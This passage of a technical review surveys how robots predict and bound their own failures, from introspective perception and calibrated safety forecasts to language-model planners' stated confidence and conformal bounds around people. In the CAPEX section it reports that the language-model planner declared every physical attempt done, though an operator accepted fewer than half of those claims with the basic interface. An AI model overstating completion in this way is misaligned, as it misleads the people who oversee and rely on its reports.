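
Many perception errors do no harm, as when a robot misjudges the depth of a poster on a wall it was never going to touch. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021) trained a robot to predict which errors would stop it from completing a trip and to choose its route accordingly.

The planner treats the map as a graph whose nodes are places and whose edges are stretches of route between them. Each edge has an expected travel time and a probability of each kind of failure. A catastrophic failure, such as a collision, ends the task. A non-catastrophic failure, such as stopping for a false obstacle, leaves the robot stuck until a person or another sensor helps it. Each kind of failure has its own recovery penalty, and the planner picks the route with the lowest expected total of travel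 time and penalties.

Suppose the delivery robot needs 60 seconds for the glass corridor and 100 seconds for the goods entrance, and a person needs 300 seconds to free it if it gets stuck. If the robot gets stuck in the corridor with probability p, its expected time there is 60 + 300p seconds. When p is 1%, this is 63 seconds, so the robot takes the corridor. When p is above about 13%, the goods entrance is quicker on average.

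The probabilities come from a two-stage predictor. Navigation failures are rare and expensive, so a network trained directly on them would have few examples and could memorise the scenery around each one. Depth errors are common, and a depth camera can label them automatically. The first stage is therefore an introspection model, like the one in IVOA, that examines small image patches and passes those with more than a 50% chance of a depth error to the second stage.

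The second stage learns which of these patches precede a navigation failure. A human operator signals each failure during the training drives, and the researchers label the suspicious patches from a fixed period before it with that failure. One network receives all the current suspicious patches in their original positions, with the rest of the image blanked out, and estimates the probability of each kind of failure. A second network examines the patches one at a time. For each kind of failure, the predictor returns the first network's probability, averaged over several frames, if the second network has found at least one patch that could cause it, and zero otherwise.

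### Combining predictions from several trips

The robot keeps a running belief about each edge and updates it after a traversal. The formula uses log odds, the logarithm of the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure:

lₜ = ln(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)) + lₜ₋₁ − l₀

Here pₜ is the predictor's output on traversal t, lₜ₋₁ is the log odds of the previous belief, and l₀ is the log odds of the prior, the probability assumed before any observation. The formula subtracts l₀ because both the prediction and the previous belief include the prior. When an actual failure occurs, a fixed probability replaces pₜ in the formula.

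With a prior of 1%, l₀ is −4.60. A prediction of 70% has log odds of 0.85. After one traversal with that prediction, lₜ is 0.85 − 4.60 + 4.60 = 0.85, so the belief is 70%. After a second traversal with the same prediction, lₜ is 0.85 + 0.85 + 4.60, or about 6.3, so the belief is 99.8%.

The second jump follows from Bayes' rule, although it looks extreme. To raise the probability of failure from 1% to 70%, an image must be 231 times as likely on a trip that fails as on one that succeeds. If the next image is equally strong evidence, it multiplies the odds of failure by 231 again.

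This is right only if the predictor was fitted to data with the same 1% failure rate and the two readings are independent. If half the training examples were failures, a prediction of 70% means that the image is only 2.3 times as likely before a failure as before a success. The belief should then rise from 1% to 2.3%, and to 5.2% after another such image. At 5.2% the robot should still take the corridor, but at 99.8% it goes round by the goods entrance. Rabiee and colleagues start every edge in a new building at the same small prior and do not describe matching it to the share of failures in the training data.

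The assumption that each trip gives independent evidence is just as doubtful. Two trips past the same pane in the same light produce almost the same image, so the second adds hardly any evidence and the belief should stay near 70%. The robot also updates its belief from images only when both networks agree on a failure. A trip without an alarm leaves the belief unchanged, so a repeated false alarm could keep the robot out of a safe corridor permanently.

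### Results in known and unfamiliar places

Rabiee and colleagues trained and tested the planner in separate places, using two simulated cities and, for a real robot, different indoor sites. They compared it with a planner that ignored the risk of failure and with a stronger baseline that counted past failures on each edge and avoided edges where the robot had often failed. The table shows the comparison with the stronger baseline.

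| Test | Tasks | Completed, new planner | Completed, failure counts | Catastrophic failures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% | 14 of 15 against 9 of 15 |
| Real maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 5 of 5 against 3 of 5 |
| Floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9 against 5 of 9 |

The failure-counting planner has to fail in a place before it can avoid it, and it cannot apply what it learns about one corridor to the next. The new planner can recognise a reflective surface it has never driven past. It was also no slower than the failure-counting planner on the tasks that both completed. In simulation, its trips took as long on average as those of a planner given the true failure probabilities.

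The simulated result is fairly convincing, with 3 incomplete tasks against 17. The real tests show a difference in the same direction, but they are small. The difference in the maze is only three tasks. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about one time in ten for the maze and one time in twenty for the building.

In a separate test in the simulated city, the predictor identified more than 70% of failures of each kind. The planner avoided a larger share, probably because a robot often gets several views of a hazard and can change its route after any of them. Most of the predictor's mistakes involved hazards that looked very different from the training examples.

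To test whether the two stages were necessary, the researchers also trained a single network on the same simulated data to predict navigation failures directly from full images. It did about as well as the two-stage predictor on new drives through the training city. In the unfamiliar city, the two-stage predictor had clearly better precision (the share of its predictions that were right) and recall (the share of actual cases it found). This supports the idea that it helps to learn about depth errors first when failures are scarce. It does not show that the probabilities are calibrated, which the log-odds formula requires.

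### Forecasting safety directly from images

The two-stage method needs a perception system whose output engineers can compare with a depth camera's, but a car that steers directly from camera images may have no obstacle map to compare. Mao and colleagues therefore labelled each image by whether the vehicle was still safe later. Besides their small physical car, they used simulations of a racing car that had to stay on the track and a cart that had to keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright.

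Their direct forecasters map recent images to a probability of safety in one step. The alternative uses a world model, a network trained to predict how the scene will change. An encoder compresses each image into a short code, a forecaster predicts the codes for later frames, and an evaluator assesses whether the predicted scene is safe. Mao and colleagues expected separating these tasks to help with forecasts further into the future, because the direct network has to learn how the car moves and what counts as safe at the same time.

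The results support this mainly for the racing car. Predictions of the safe-or-unsafe labels were scored with F1, which combines precision and recall. For the racing car at 180 frames ahead, the best world-model version scored 79% and the best direct version 75%. The world model already led by 6 points at 60 frames, so its advantage was not limited to distant forecasts. At the longest horizons for the other two systems, the best versions of each type tied at 95% for the pole and 77% for the physical car.

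With a world model, the evaluator learns from real images but has to judge predicted ones, which may be blurred or distorted. For the racing car, the evaluator's F1 score fell from 99.6% on real images to 63.9% on 500 badly distorted predictions. The researchers raised it to 81.7% by altering each image in several ways and adjusting the evaluator until it gave similar, confident answers to all the versions. However, this adjustment rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right, and they did not report its effect on calibration.

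The labels missed many unsafe outcomes at long range. For the physical car at 90 frames, the forecasters labeled between 37% and 48% of unsafe outcomes as safe. With well-calibrated probabilities, a planner could be stricter and reject a route at a 5% chance of leaving the lane instead of 50%. Mao and colleagues tried several recalibration curves on held-out data and kept the one with the lowest ECE. The table gives ECE before and after recalibration at the longest horizon, for a direct forecaster with a simple image network and for the world-model version that did best on the racing car.

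| Benchmark | Frames ahead | Direct, before → after | World model, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car (simulated) | 180 | 0.139 → 0.009 | 0.052 → 0.0002 |
| Cart and pole (simulated) | 30 | 0.739 → 0.006 | 0.259 → 0.011 |
| Small car (physical) | 90 | 0.280 → 0.075 | 0.221 → 0.146 |

Recalibration lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in 71 of 72 cases, which covered eight forecasters at three horizons on each benchmark. Part of the initial error probably came from the training data, which the researchers had resampled to contain equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. The errors remaining after recalibration were largest on the physical car, reaching 0.235 for one direct forecaster.

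The size of the improvement is less certain because some of these figures are inconsistent with the paper's Brier scores. ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score. For the direct forecaster on the pole task, the Brier score before recalibration is 0.190, so ECE can be at most 0.435.

### What the error bound covers

Mao and colleagues also use conformal prediction, which sets a bound from past errors, to put a margin of error around each forecast. They sort held-out forecasts by probability and divide them into bins of equal size. From each bin they repeatedly draw a random batch and measure the gap between the batch's average forecast and the fraction of its cases that turned out safe. They set the bin's margin c to cover 95% of these gaps, so a forecast g in that bin becomes the interval from g − c to g + c.

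The researchers' theorem supports the claim that the average forecast in a new batch from the same bin will be within c of the observed frequency at least 95% of the time. That is weaker than their claim that this interval contains the true probability of safety in 95% of cases, and it does not cover single situations.

Suppose a bin holds 500 frames from straight track, where the car stays safe 99% of the time, and 500 from bends, where it stays safe 81% of the time. The forecaster gives 90% for every frame. This matches the bin's average, so the margin may be as small as 3 points. But on every bend, the true chance of staying safe is 81%, well below the interval of 87% to 93%. The planner has to handle each bend individually, and bends are where it most needs an accurate forecast.

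On test data, the margins covered about 96% of the errors for both simulations and 98.5% for the physical car, as the theorem guarantees. They averaged 9 percentage points for the racing car, 4 for the pole and 6 for the physical car. Margins of this size may be narrow enough for choosing between a risky bend and a safe straight, but a robot that should stop at a collision chance of 1 in 10,000 needs far narrower ones.

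### Failures missing from the data

Rabiee and Biswas acknowledge in the 2023 paper that a learned introspection model can fail on inputs unlike its training data, but argue that automatic labelling lets robots keep collecting examples wherever they work, so fewer inputs remain unfamiliar. This works better for depth errors than for collisions, since a robot can compare depth readings on every trip but learns little about collisions it avoids. Recalibrating on ordinary trips does not solve this problem. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, found that temperature scaling still left an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.218 on a small physical car in conditions such as darkness and delayed images.

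Engineers can easily produce failures in simulation. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes a system that steers instruments through blood vessels, a task in which nobody would deliberately cause real failures to collect data. After training the navigation policy, the researchers ran it in simulation and used its successes and failures to train a separate network that estimates the chance of failure within the next 20 control steps. Like other estimates that rely on a model, these forecasts can be wrong if the simulator doesn't match a real patient well.

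More recordings do not help if the sensors miss the cause of failure. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot poured rice from a bottle. A world model that used only camera images gave many spills a lower probability than a model with additional sensors did. Calibrating the threshold for accepting a plan corrected for these low estimates, but it made the controller overly cautious because the camera-only model still could not predict spills consistently. In the glass corridor, the same correction would make the robot avoid open floor as well as glass.

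Another remedy is to watch for prediction errors while the robot is moving. *When World Models Lie* (2026) presents a safety filter that compares the world model's predictions with what happens and adjusts itself when they diverge. The filter was safer than existing methods in simulation and on real hardware. But it can respond only after the predictions have begun to go wrong, and the paper offers no formal guarantee that it will respond in time.

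## Taking confidence from language-model planners and learned robot policies

An introspection model recognises only failures that resemble its training records. If the delivery robot has never met plastic sheeting across a corridor, its records contain no example of it, but a general model trained on vast numbers of texts and images may have learned that builders hang such sheeting, that laser pulses can pass through it and that wheels can catch in it. If the same model plans the robot's movements, engineers can ask it how likely the plan is to work, and they can do this for any other task without training a new predictor. Many of the networks that drive robots already compute scores for their actions, and reading those scores takes almost no extra computation.

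Engineers can obtain a confidence estimate in three ways. They can prompt the planner to write a probability next to each step of its plan, calculate a probability from the scores a network gives to possible actions, or train a separate predictor on the network's internal states, which are the numbers it computes on the way from image to action. The first method suits general language models. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions, were developed from language models. However, Zollo and Zemel (2025) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* that current ones cannot be expected to answer questions about their confidence in an action.

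### Confidence from action scores

OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters, describes each movement of a robot arm with seven numbers, six for motion and one for the gripper. It divides the range of each number into bins, gives every bin a probability and picks the most probable one. Zollo and Zemel estimate the model's confidence in a movement by averaging the probabilities of the seven selected bins. If these are 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.70, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.99, the confidence is 0.83.

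This average measures the network's certainty about its next movement. The network learned by imitating demonstrations, which contain no information about whether its own attempts succeed. There is still some reason to expect the average to be linked to success, because an unfamiliar or ambiguous scene tends both to lower the probability of the selected bin and to make failure more likely.

Zollo and Zemel tested four models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate or opening a drawer. Other researchers had already trained the models further on these tasks. Each model attempted four groups of ten tasks, with 50 starting positions per task, for a total of 500 trials per group. Including compressed versions of one model, OpenVLA, there were 22 combinations of model and group. For confidence measured before the first movement, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged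 from 0.046 for MolmoAct, on a group where it succeeded in 94% of trials, to 0.381 for OpenVLA, on a harder group where it succeeded in 53%.

The Brier scores are less encouraging. Always forecasting the group's overall success rate would have scored better than the model's confidence in all 22 combinations. The margin was often small, but for OpenVLA on the harder group, the constant forecast would have scored 0.249, compared with 0.398 for the model. Nobody knows the success rate exactly in advance, but the comparison still means that miscalibration worsened the model's scores more than resolution improved them.

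Confidence became more informative once the robot was moving. In six combinations the researchers followed through the task, calibration improved sharply until about the halfway point, then levelled off or worsened. Near the end, a robot may still give its next movement a high probability after dropping the object for good. Averaging confidence over all steps so far improved the Brier score but usually made ECE worse.

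In these trials, the robot succeeds if the object ends up where it was told to put it. A robot that delivers the bowl after knocking over a glass can therefore succeed, while one that hovers harmlessly until time runs out fails. In the stopping rule p > C / L, p is the chance of damage, which may be much lower or higher than the chance of failing the task. Zollo and Zemel dealt more directly with hazards in a demonstration where a simulated robot had to put a wine bottle on a rack. They considered stopping the robot whenever its confidence was in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task and its gripper was within a few inches of an object. In one trial, this rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over. In another, it would have interrupted a grasp that led to success. They offer these trials as illustrations and did not measure how many accidents the rule would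 prevent.

### Rewording the instruction and rescaling the action

Slightly rewording an instruction can change a vision-language-action model's confidence even when the task stays the same. Zollo and Zemel therefore had a language model write 20 rewordings of each instruction, ran the first image through the network with each one, and averaged the confidences. The robot still acted on the original wording. For OpenVLA, this cut expected calibration error (ECE) by 24% to 40% on three groups of tasks, for example from 0.088 to 0.053. The other three models were tested on only one group, where ECE changed by 7% or less and rose slightly for MolmoAct. The first movement OpenVLA predicted from a reworded instruction matched the original in all six motion numbers in only 10% to 43% of cases, although the differences were mostly small. The averaged confidence therefore partly describes movements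 the robot did not make.

The second remedy starts from the finding that some of the seven numbers are better calibrated than others, with ECE differing by up to a factor of two. The researchers fitted a separate Platt curve to each:

confidence = (1/7) Σ σ(a_d p_d + b_d)

Here p_d is the probability of the selected bin for number d, and a_d and b_d come from the outcomes of 100 trials. In some cases, ECE was almost 20% lower than with a single curve for the average. Neither remedy changes the robot's actions, and the researchers tested both only in simulation and mostly on familiar kinds of task.

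### A predictor that reads internal states

Some newer policies produce no bin probabilities to average. π0.5, for example, gradually turns random noise into a continuous trajectory. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) leave such a policy unchanged and train a small extra network on its internal states to estimate how familiar the current situation is.

At each step, the extra network combines the internal states for the image and instruction, the position of the arm and gripper, and the step number. The step number matters because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after a lift. The researchers assign 64 random coin flips, each +1 or −1, to every step of the successful demonstrations and train the network to reproduce them. If a situation occurs n times, the network's best answer is the average of its n sets of flips. After one occurrence, the mean square of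 that answer is 1. After 100 occurrences, the positive and negative flips mostly cancel, and the mean square is about 0.01. A high value therefore marks a situation that is rare in successful demonstrations.

The researchers take the running average or the maximum of these values so far, u, and convert it with a Platt curve that can only fall as u rises:

P(success) = σ(β − αu), with α ≥ 0

Only this last step uses trials with known outcomes, 50 per group of tasks for π0.5. A confidence estimate took 65 milliseconds with OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, compared with 713 milliseconds for averaging over rewordings.

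The method assumes that familiar situations usually end in success. That assumption is reasonable for a gripper in an odd position, but not for a hazard that doesn't change the image, such as a clean pane of glass.

Huang and colleagues report good results in simulation and say that the confidence estimates stay informative on a physical arm. The table compares the estimates' Brier scores with those of a constant forecast equal to the actual success rate. The constant forecast's scores are calculated from the success rates they report. The simulation figures are averages over three groups of LIBERO tasks.

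| Policy and setting | Success rate | Constant forecast | VLAConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, simulated, before moving | 78% | 0.163 | 0.161 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, simulated, halfway | 78% | 0.163 | 0.107 |
| π0.5, simulated, before moving | 91% | 0.079 | 0.082 |
| π0.5, simulated, halfway | 91% | 0.079 | 0.067 |
| Physical arm, placing a cup | 96% | 0.038 | 0.053 |
| Physical arm, putting a toy duck in a cooker | 81% | 0.153 | 0.155 |
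| Physical arm, folding a towel | 50% | 0.250 | 0.271 |

VLAConf is about as good as the constant forecast before the robot moves, and better halfway through the task. For π0.5, it also ranks trials well at the halfway point, with an AUROC of 0.876. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure receives a lower confidence than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. A simple linear predictor trained on the same internal states reached 0.731.

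Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers located the halfway point. For successful trials, they counted back from the moment of success. Failed trials presumably ran to the time limit, so their halfway point came later. A predictor given the step number can exploit this difference, which would not be available to a robot in the middle of a task. Without the step number, the halfway Brier score for OpenVLA-OFT was 0.166, no better than the constant forecast. With it, the score on one group was 0.007, which is suspiciously close to perfect. The step number may also help legitimately, by showing when an open gripper is out of place, and this test cannot separate the two effects.

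On the physical arm, VLAConf did worse than the constant forecast in all three tasks. These tests had only about 50 trials each, and nobody knows the exact success rate beforehand. For towel folding, however, always predicting 50% would have scored 0.25 without that knowledge.

The researchers also changed the simulated objects, layouts, lighting and tasks. VLAConf's Brier scores remained low, but the researchers had refitted its curve to new outcomes for each kind of change. When the task itself changed, the policies succeeded in only 2% to 4% of trials, so predicting failure every time would also have scored well. These results do not show that the confidence carries over to an unseen task without new outcomes for refitting. The changes that the researchers label "semantic" produced severe overconfidence. Under these changes, π0.5 failed in 3.4% of trials, ECE and the Brier score were both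 0.034, and log loss was 0.94, about six times that of a constant forecast. These scores are what results from predicting success with practically 100% confidence in every trial, including the ones that fail.

In a further test, a stronger policy briefly took over from π0.5 in the trials where confidence fell lowest. Giving help in 10% of 300 simulated trials raised success from 88.7% to 94.7%. Giving help at a fixed time instead, in 9% of trials, raised it to 91.0%. When nearly a third of trials received help, using a fixed time worked slightly better. The researchers used complete recordings to choose which trials received help, so a robot could not apply the same rule while working.

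### Training the policy's own scores on outcomes

Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, changes the policy itself so that its action scores carry information about success. OpenVLA first attempts each task many times. The training program then pairs an image from a successful attempt with one from a failed attempt at the same task, taken after nearly the same fraction of the attempt. It penalises the network when the confidence for the success, c⁺, does not exceed the confidence for the failure, c⁻, by at least 0.2:

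loss = max(0, 0.2 − c⁺ + c⁻)²

The loss is 0.15², or 0.0225, if the confidences are 0.70 and 0.65, and zero if they are 0.70 and 0.45. The training keeps OpenVLA's original weights fixed and adjusts about 8 million added weights.

Godwin used the harder group of LIBERO tasks, on which Zollo and Zemel had found OpenVLA's calibration to be worst. The original action scores distinguished failures from successes slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.449. After training, the AUROC of the same scores was 0.733. Godwin took the measurements after 130 and 260 steps regardless of the trial's outcome, which avoids the problem with VLAConf's halfway point.

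The 100 test trials used new starting positions for the same ten tasks, so the results don't cover unseen tasks. The trials also measured only ranking, and the training is designed only to create a gap in confidence between successes and failures, so a confidence of 0.7 need not mean a 70% chance of success.

Retraining a policy can change the robot's actions as well as its confidence. The original policy succeeded in 58 of the 100 test trials, and three retrained versions succeeded in 58, 54 and 53, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. An engineer can avoid this risk by leaving the policy unchanged and using a linear predictor to estimate confidence from its internal states. This predictor had an AUROC of 0.644, and the 95% interval for CalVLA's advantage over it runs from −0.01 to 0.20. On this evidence, the separate predictor is the safer choice until a larger test shows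 a clear gain from retraining.

### Asking a planner to forecast its own movements

*CAPEX* (Aarya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes confidence directly from the planner. It uses GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, to operate robot arms and collect demonstrations for training other policies. Calling the model after every small movement is slow and expensive, so the model may plan up to 24 waypoints at once. The robot must then decide how many to execute before taking new images and calling the model again.

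For each waypoint, the model gives a position, an orientation, a gripper command and a probability q that the arm will reach it without stalling or stopping on contact, given that it reached the earlier ones. The robot's control software then reports the outcome for every waypoint the arm tried to reach, so nobody has to label the outcomes.

Before each attempt, the program fits a correction to all earlier attempts at the same task:

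p̂ = σ(w₀ + w₁ ln(q / (1 − q)) + w₂φ₂ + … + w₇φ₇)

The values φ₂ to φ₇ describe the movement: whether the gripper will be closed, how many gripper commands have come before, the length and vertical part of the movement, the distance to the last point the model located in an image, and the waypoint's place in the plan. The fit starts with w₁ = 1 and the other weights at zero, so p̂ equals q until there are outcomes to learn from. The robot always executes the first waypoint and continues until it comes to one with p̂ below 0.5. The table shows a plan for closing a fridge door.

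| Waypoint | Stated | Corrected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | reached |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.54 | reached |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | reached |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.84 | reached |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.84 | reached |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.67 | stalled |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.40 | not run |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.42 | not run |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.53 | not run |

The threshold applies to each waypoint separately. Multiplying the first six corrected probabilities gives only a 19% chance that the arm reaches all six, yet the rule commits the arm to them. This is acceptable when a stall means only a short delay and another call to the model. A planner that must avoid collisions would have to limit the risk over the whole run.

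Across 8,458 waypoints in a simulated kitchen, the stated probability of success averaged 0.94, but the arm reached only 70% of its targets. Correcting the probabilities using earlier attempts lowered the expected calibration error from 0.24 to 0.05 and raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.75. It also increased the share of plans the program cut short from 0.4% to 43.9%.

The complete system succeeded in 193 of 360 simulated attempts, compared with 45 for the same model planning one waypoint at a time. Most of that gain came from something other than corrected confidence. The complete system also had longer plans, a fuller prompt, a tool for locating points in an image and a memory of past successes. When Aarya and colleagues erased everything from earlier attempts, including the data for the correction, the system succeeded in 162 of 341 attempts, compared with 185 of the same 341 when it kept them.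 Some of the remaining difference may come from the remembered examples. On a physical robot with two arms, success rose from 18 of 40 attempts to 40 of 42, but the program used the stated probabilities without correcting them.

These labels come closer to physical hazards than LIBERO's do, because a contact stop can mean that the arm has struck something. But the label also covers an arm that stalls in free space, and some contact is intended, as when a finger presses a button. To estimate the chance of a harmful collision, a planner would have to record such collisions separately.

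### Learned phrasing or knowledge of the robot

A language model may write "0.9" because confident plans in its training text contain such numbers, and the figure may have little to do with the robot and setting at hand. The uncorrected results from CAPEX largely support this view. About 95% of the waypoints received at least 0.8, and the AUROC was 0.57, only slightly better than guessing. On the physical robot, GPT-6 Astra ended every attempt by declaring the task done. The human operator accepted 18 of 40 such claims (45%) with the basic interface and 40 of 42 (95%) with the complete system.

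A language model's stated confidence can be useful whatever its origin, provided that outcomes show how reliable it is. Conformal methods, which can make a language-model planner ask for help, use past outcomes differently, to bound the error. The corrected probabilities in CAPEX agree well with the observed frequencies, which supports the use of stated confidence as far as calibration goes. It is less clear that the model's own judgement is responsible for the improvement. Correcting the stated number alone would keep the order of the waypoints within an attempt, so most of the rise in AUROC probably comes from the six facts about the movement and from the robot's record on each task. Refitting the correction without the stated number would show how much the model's answer adds.

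The correction also weakens the original case for using a general model, which was that it could judge situations for which no failure data exist. On the first attempt at a task, CAPEX has only the model's stated probability, which is badly overconfident. Outcomes soon correct this overconfidence for stalls, which are frequent and do little harm, but not for collisions, which are rare.

*D-World* (Wen and Wang, 2026) has a language model estimate its confidence in each planned movement but doesn't use that estimate to decide whether the robot moves. One language-model agent writes a simulation of the scene from camera images, and a second, the planning agent, tries out movements in it. For each short stretch of movement, the planning agent lists the expected results and estimates the probability that the real robot will achieve them. The software records this probability and passes it to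 the agent that built the scene. A separate check runs the movement in the simulation and blocks it if the robot would exceed its limits or an expected result would not occur.

In tests on a two-armed robot that handled a towel and a toaster, Wen and Wang found that expected results sometimes did not occur even when stated confidence was high. They argue that the measured gap between prediction and result is more useful than stated confidence because it can point to a specific error in the simulated scene. In one attempt, the simulated gripper lifted a slice of bread while the real slice stayed in its rack. The planning agent reduced the slice's assumed thickness from 20 to 12 mm, which reproduced the slip in simulation, and the robot tried again with the corrected scene.

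But the failed grasp had passed the check, because the error was in the simulation the check relied on. The check also tests only one version of the scene and sets no limit on contact forces.

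## Bounding the error instead of stating a probability

A planner may be able to avoid a glass wall without knowing how likely each error is. If the robot's map rarely misplaces a pane by more than 30 cm, the robot can pass safely by keeping an extra 30 cm from every pane. The designer decides what "rarely" means, for example on no more than 5% of trips, and can then find the matching distance from past errors alone, whatever caused them. A crude predictor or an overconfident language model needs a wider bound than a good predictor, but its bound can hold just as often.

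### Protection levels in satellite navigation

Aircraft have relied on such bounds since 2003, when the American system WAAS entered service. WAAS and its European counterpart EGNOS check GPS signals at ground stations whose positions are known exactly, then broadcast corrections and estimates of the remaining error. From these, the receiver on the aircraft computes a protection level, a distance that its position error should almost never exceed. Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset (2006), in *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO*, give the vertical protection level as

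VPL = K √(Σ sᵢ² σᵢ²)

σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error in the measured distance to satellite i, and sᵢ, which depends on where the satellites are in the sky, is the effect of that error on the computed height. For landing approaches, K is 5.33, because a normally distributed error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations once in 10 million cases.

Each type of approach also has an alert limit, the largest error allowed. EUSPA's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) Service Definition Document* (2023) lists the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) requirements. For the most demanding approaches EGNOS supports, the vertical alert limit is between 10 and 35 m. The risk of an error beyond the alert limit without a timely warning must not exceed 2 in 10 million per approach.

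The receiver cannot measure its true error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. If the square root in the formula comes to 4 m, the protection level is 21 m and an approach with a 35 m limit can go ahead. At 7 m, the protection level is 37 m, and the receiver declares the service unavailable for that approach even if its position is right. An error larger than the protection level is called misleading information. The European Space Agency (ESA) calls the information hazardously misleading if the error also exceeds the alert limit. The table shows the possible results for a limit of 35 m.

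| True error | Protection level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 21 m | Approach allowed |
| 3 m | 37 m | Service unavailable |
| 25 m | 21 m | Misleading information |
| 38 m | 21 m | Hazardously misleading information |

The weak point is K, which assumes that errors are normally distributed with an average of zero. Roturier and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may have neither property. ICAO found no general remedy and left the designers of each system to prove that their σ values are large enough. Pullen, Walter and Enge write in *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users* that the normal distribution almost never applies at such small probabilities. The formula also doesn't cover faults, so designers need separate protection against them. According to a US National Academies account of WAAS, the project's most important lesson was the need to model these threats, and such models were what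 it most lacked at the start.

The bounds have nevertheless held up well, partly because they are so wide. Pullen and colleagues examined WAAS records from 2004 to 2010, which they estimate to contain between 28 and 140 million independent readings. They compared the largest error in each three-month period with the protection level at that moment, and found that the protection level was on average more than five times the error. This wide margin also makes the service unavailable for some approaches that aircraft could have flown safely.

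### Split conformal prediction

Nobody knows the distribution of a delivery robot's errors well enough to choose K. Split conformal prediction finds a bound without assuming any particular distribution. It splits the data and computes the bound from held-out trips.

Suppose the robot predicts where people in a corridor will be over the next two seconds. The engineer takes 99 recorded trips and scores each one by the largest distance between a predicted position and the actual one. The engineer then takes the 95th smallest score, say 60 cm. On a new trip, the planner draws a circle with a 60 cm radius around each predicted position, enlarges it to allow for the size of the person and the robot, and keeps out of the enlarged area.

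To see why this works, add the new trip's score to the 99 recorded ones. If the trips are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 scores is equally likely, the new score has the same chance of taking each rank from 1 to 100. If its rank is 95 or lower, at most 94 recorded scores are smaller, so it cannot exceed the 95th smallest. The chance of this is 95 in 100, or slightly more if some scores are equal. For n recorded trips and a permitted failure rate α, the engineer uses the score with rank

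k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The share of cases that stay within the bound is its coverage, here at least 95%.

This argument holds for any predictor, even a poor one. If a person walks at 1.4 m/s, a predictor that assumes everybody stands still will be wrong by 2.8 m after two seconds. Its bound would still hold on 95% of trips, but it would be so wide that the planner would find no way through the corridor.

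The score has to be the largest error of the trip because a single large error can cause a collision. If the engineer instead set a separate 95% bound for each of 20 moments, and the errors were independent, all 20 bounds would hold on only 36% of trips. Successive errors are usually similar, which raises this figure by an unknown amount. When the score is the largest error, the engineer doesn't need to know how the errors are related.

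If the bound holds and the robot stays outside the enlarged areas, it cannot hit any of the people whose positions it predicted. The chance of such a collision is therefore at most 5%. It is usually lower, because someone who leaves the circle may walk away from the robot.

### Planning around people

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, put such bounds into a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then replans. They demonstrated it on a simulated car at an intersection full of pedestrians. The method works with any predictor of the pedestrians' paths. They call the controller provably safe, meaning safe at the rate the user chooses. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, point out that the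 earlier work used a failure rate of 5%, far too high for certification, and assumed that the robot knew exactly where people were.

Thumm and colleagues applied the method to a robot arm that works beside a person and has to estimate the person's position from cameras. A network predicts where 13 of the person's joints will be at 10 moments over the next 0.4 seconds, and conformal prediction puts a sphere around each predicted position. Every 4 milliseconds, a safety program checks that the arm can stop before it reaches the space the person might occupy. The usual alternative, based on the industrial standard ISO 13855, assumes any part of the body can move at 2 m/s in any direction.

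The table compares this alternative with two conformal bounds and with an uncalibrated bound that is calculated from the network's own error estimates and assumes normally distributed errors. The first conformal bound treats each joint and moment separately, while the second uses the largest score in the whole prediction. Both aim for 99.99% coverage. The last column gives an upper limit, at 99.999% confidence, on how often the arm touches the person after the program has approved the movement.

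| Bound | Median volume | Predictions with a miss | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s in any direction | 0.686 m³ | 0.29% | 0.00000016 |
| Conformal, separate | 0.090 m³ | 1.3% | 0.00000095 |
| Conformal, largest score | 0.413 m³ | 0.046% | 0.00000002 |
| Uncalibrated | 0.011 m³ | 18% | 0.016 |

The separate bounds take up 7.6 times less space than the standard's assumption, so the arm can keep working closer to the person. Without calibration, the regions are smaller still, but they fail too often to be useful for safety. The separate bounds miss at least one of the 130 predicted positions in 1.3% of predictions. Bounds based on the largest score do so in 0.046%, but they need more than four times the volume.

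A miss is dangerous only if the arm then touches the person. To estimate how often that happens, Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot. With the separate bounds, contact occurred four times. This puts the upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures just below one per million hours, the requirement collaborative robots commonly have to meet. This estimate depends on the simulated workplace, where the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. The researchers say that certification requires this result as well as safeguards against hardware and software faults.

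Both conformal bounds missed their targets on the test data. The separate bounds failed 1.6 times in 10,000 instead of once, and at least one of the largest-score bounds failed in 4.6 predictions per 10,000. This is probably because the calibration recordings came from one person and the test recordings from another, so the two sets were not exchangeable.

### Obstacles that perception misses

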